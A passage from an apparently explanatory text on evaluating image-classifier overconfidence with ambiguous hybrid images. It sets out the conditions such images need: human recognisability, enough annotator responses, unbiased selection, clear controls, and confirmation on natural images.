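| 0.18%, like the 18 digits in MNIST | 9 | 0.0009 |
| 5% | 250 | 0.024 |

The fault is the same in both rows, and a set of hybrids could reveal it equally well in either case. But hybrids can't show which row applies, because the tester decides how many to make.

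### What a diagnostic hybrid needs

A hybrid needs to meet four conditions before a confident answer to it is good evidence of a fault that matters in use.

For a hybrid image to be valid, people should recognise at least one of the task's classes in it. It is best to ask them this separately, as Wei and colleagues did, because someone who has to pick one of ten digits will pick one even for a smudge.

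The tester needs to know how people's answers divide among all the classes, and six answers per image are too few. With 51 answers, as in CIFAR-10H, the observed share for each class will usually be between 36% and 64% if the image is evenly ambiguous between two classes. This is precise enough to show that a confidence of 0.98 is too high, but not to tell whether 0.5 or 0.6 is better.

Some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Wei and colleagues trained a separate network on each person's answers, and for 241 of 246 people it predicted their answers better than a network trained on everyone's. In SQUID-E, people's ratings correlated at 0.67 with other people's ratings and at 0.79 with their own five months later. Answers from one narrow group may therefore be a poor reference for everyone else, particularly when recognising the image takes cultural knowledge.

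Images should not be selected for the set based on the confidence of the classifier under test or on the uncertainty measure under test. If several classifiers help to make the images, each should have the same role, as in the experiments by Golan and colleagues. The set should also include clear images from the same generator as a control.

**Transfer to natural images.** The fault should also appear on real images about which people are similarly divided. A few hundred may be enough, because they only need to confirm what a larger set of hybrids has shown. A tester needs this confirmation to claim that a classifier will be overconfident about real patients or real handwriting, but not to make a claim about a mechanism alone.
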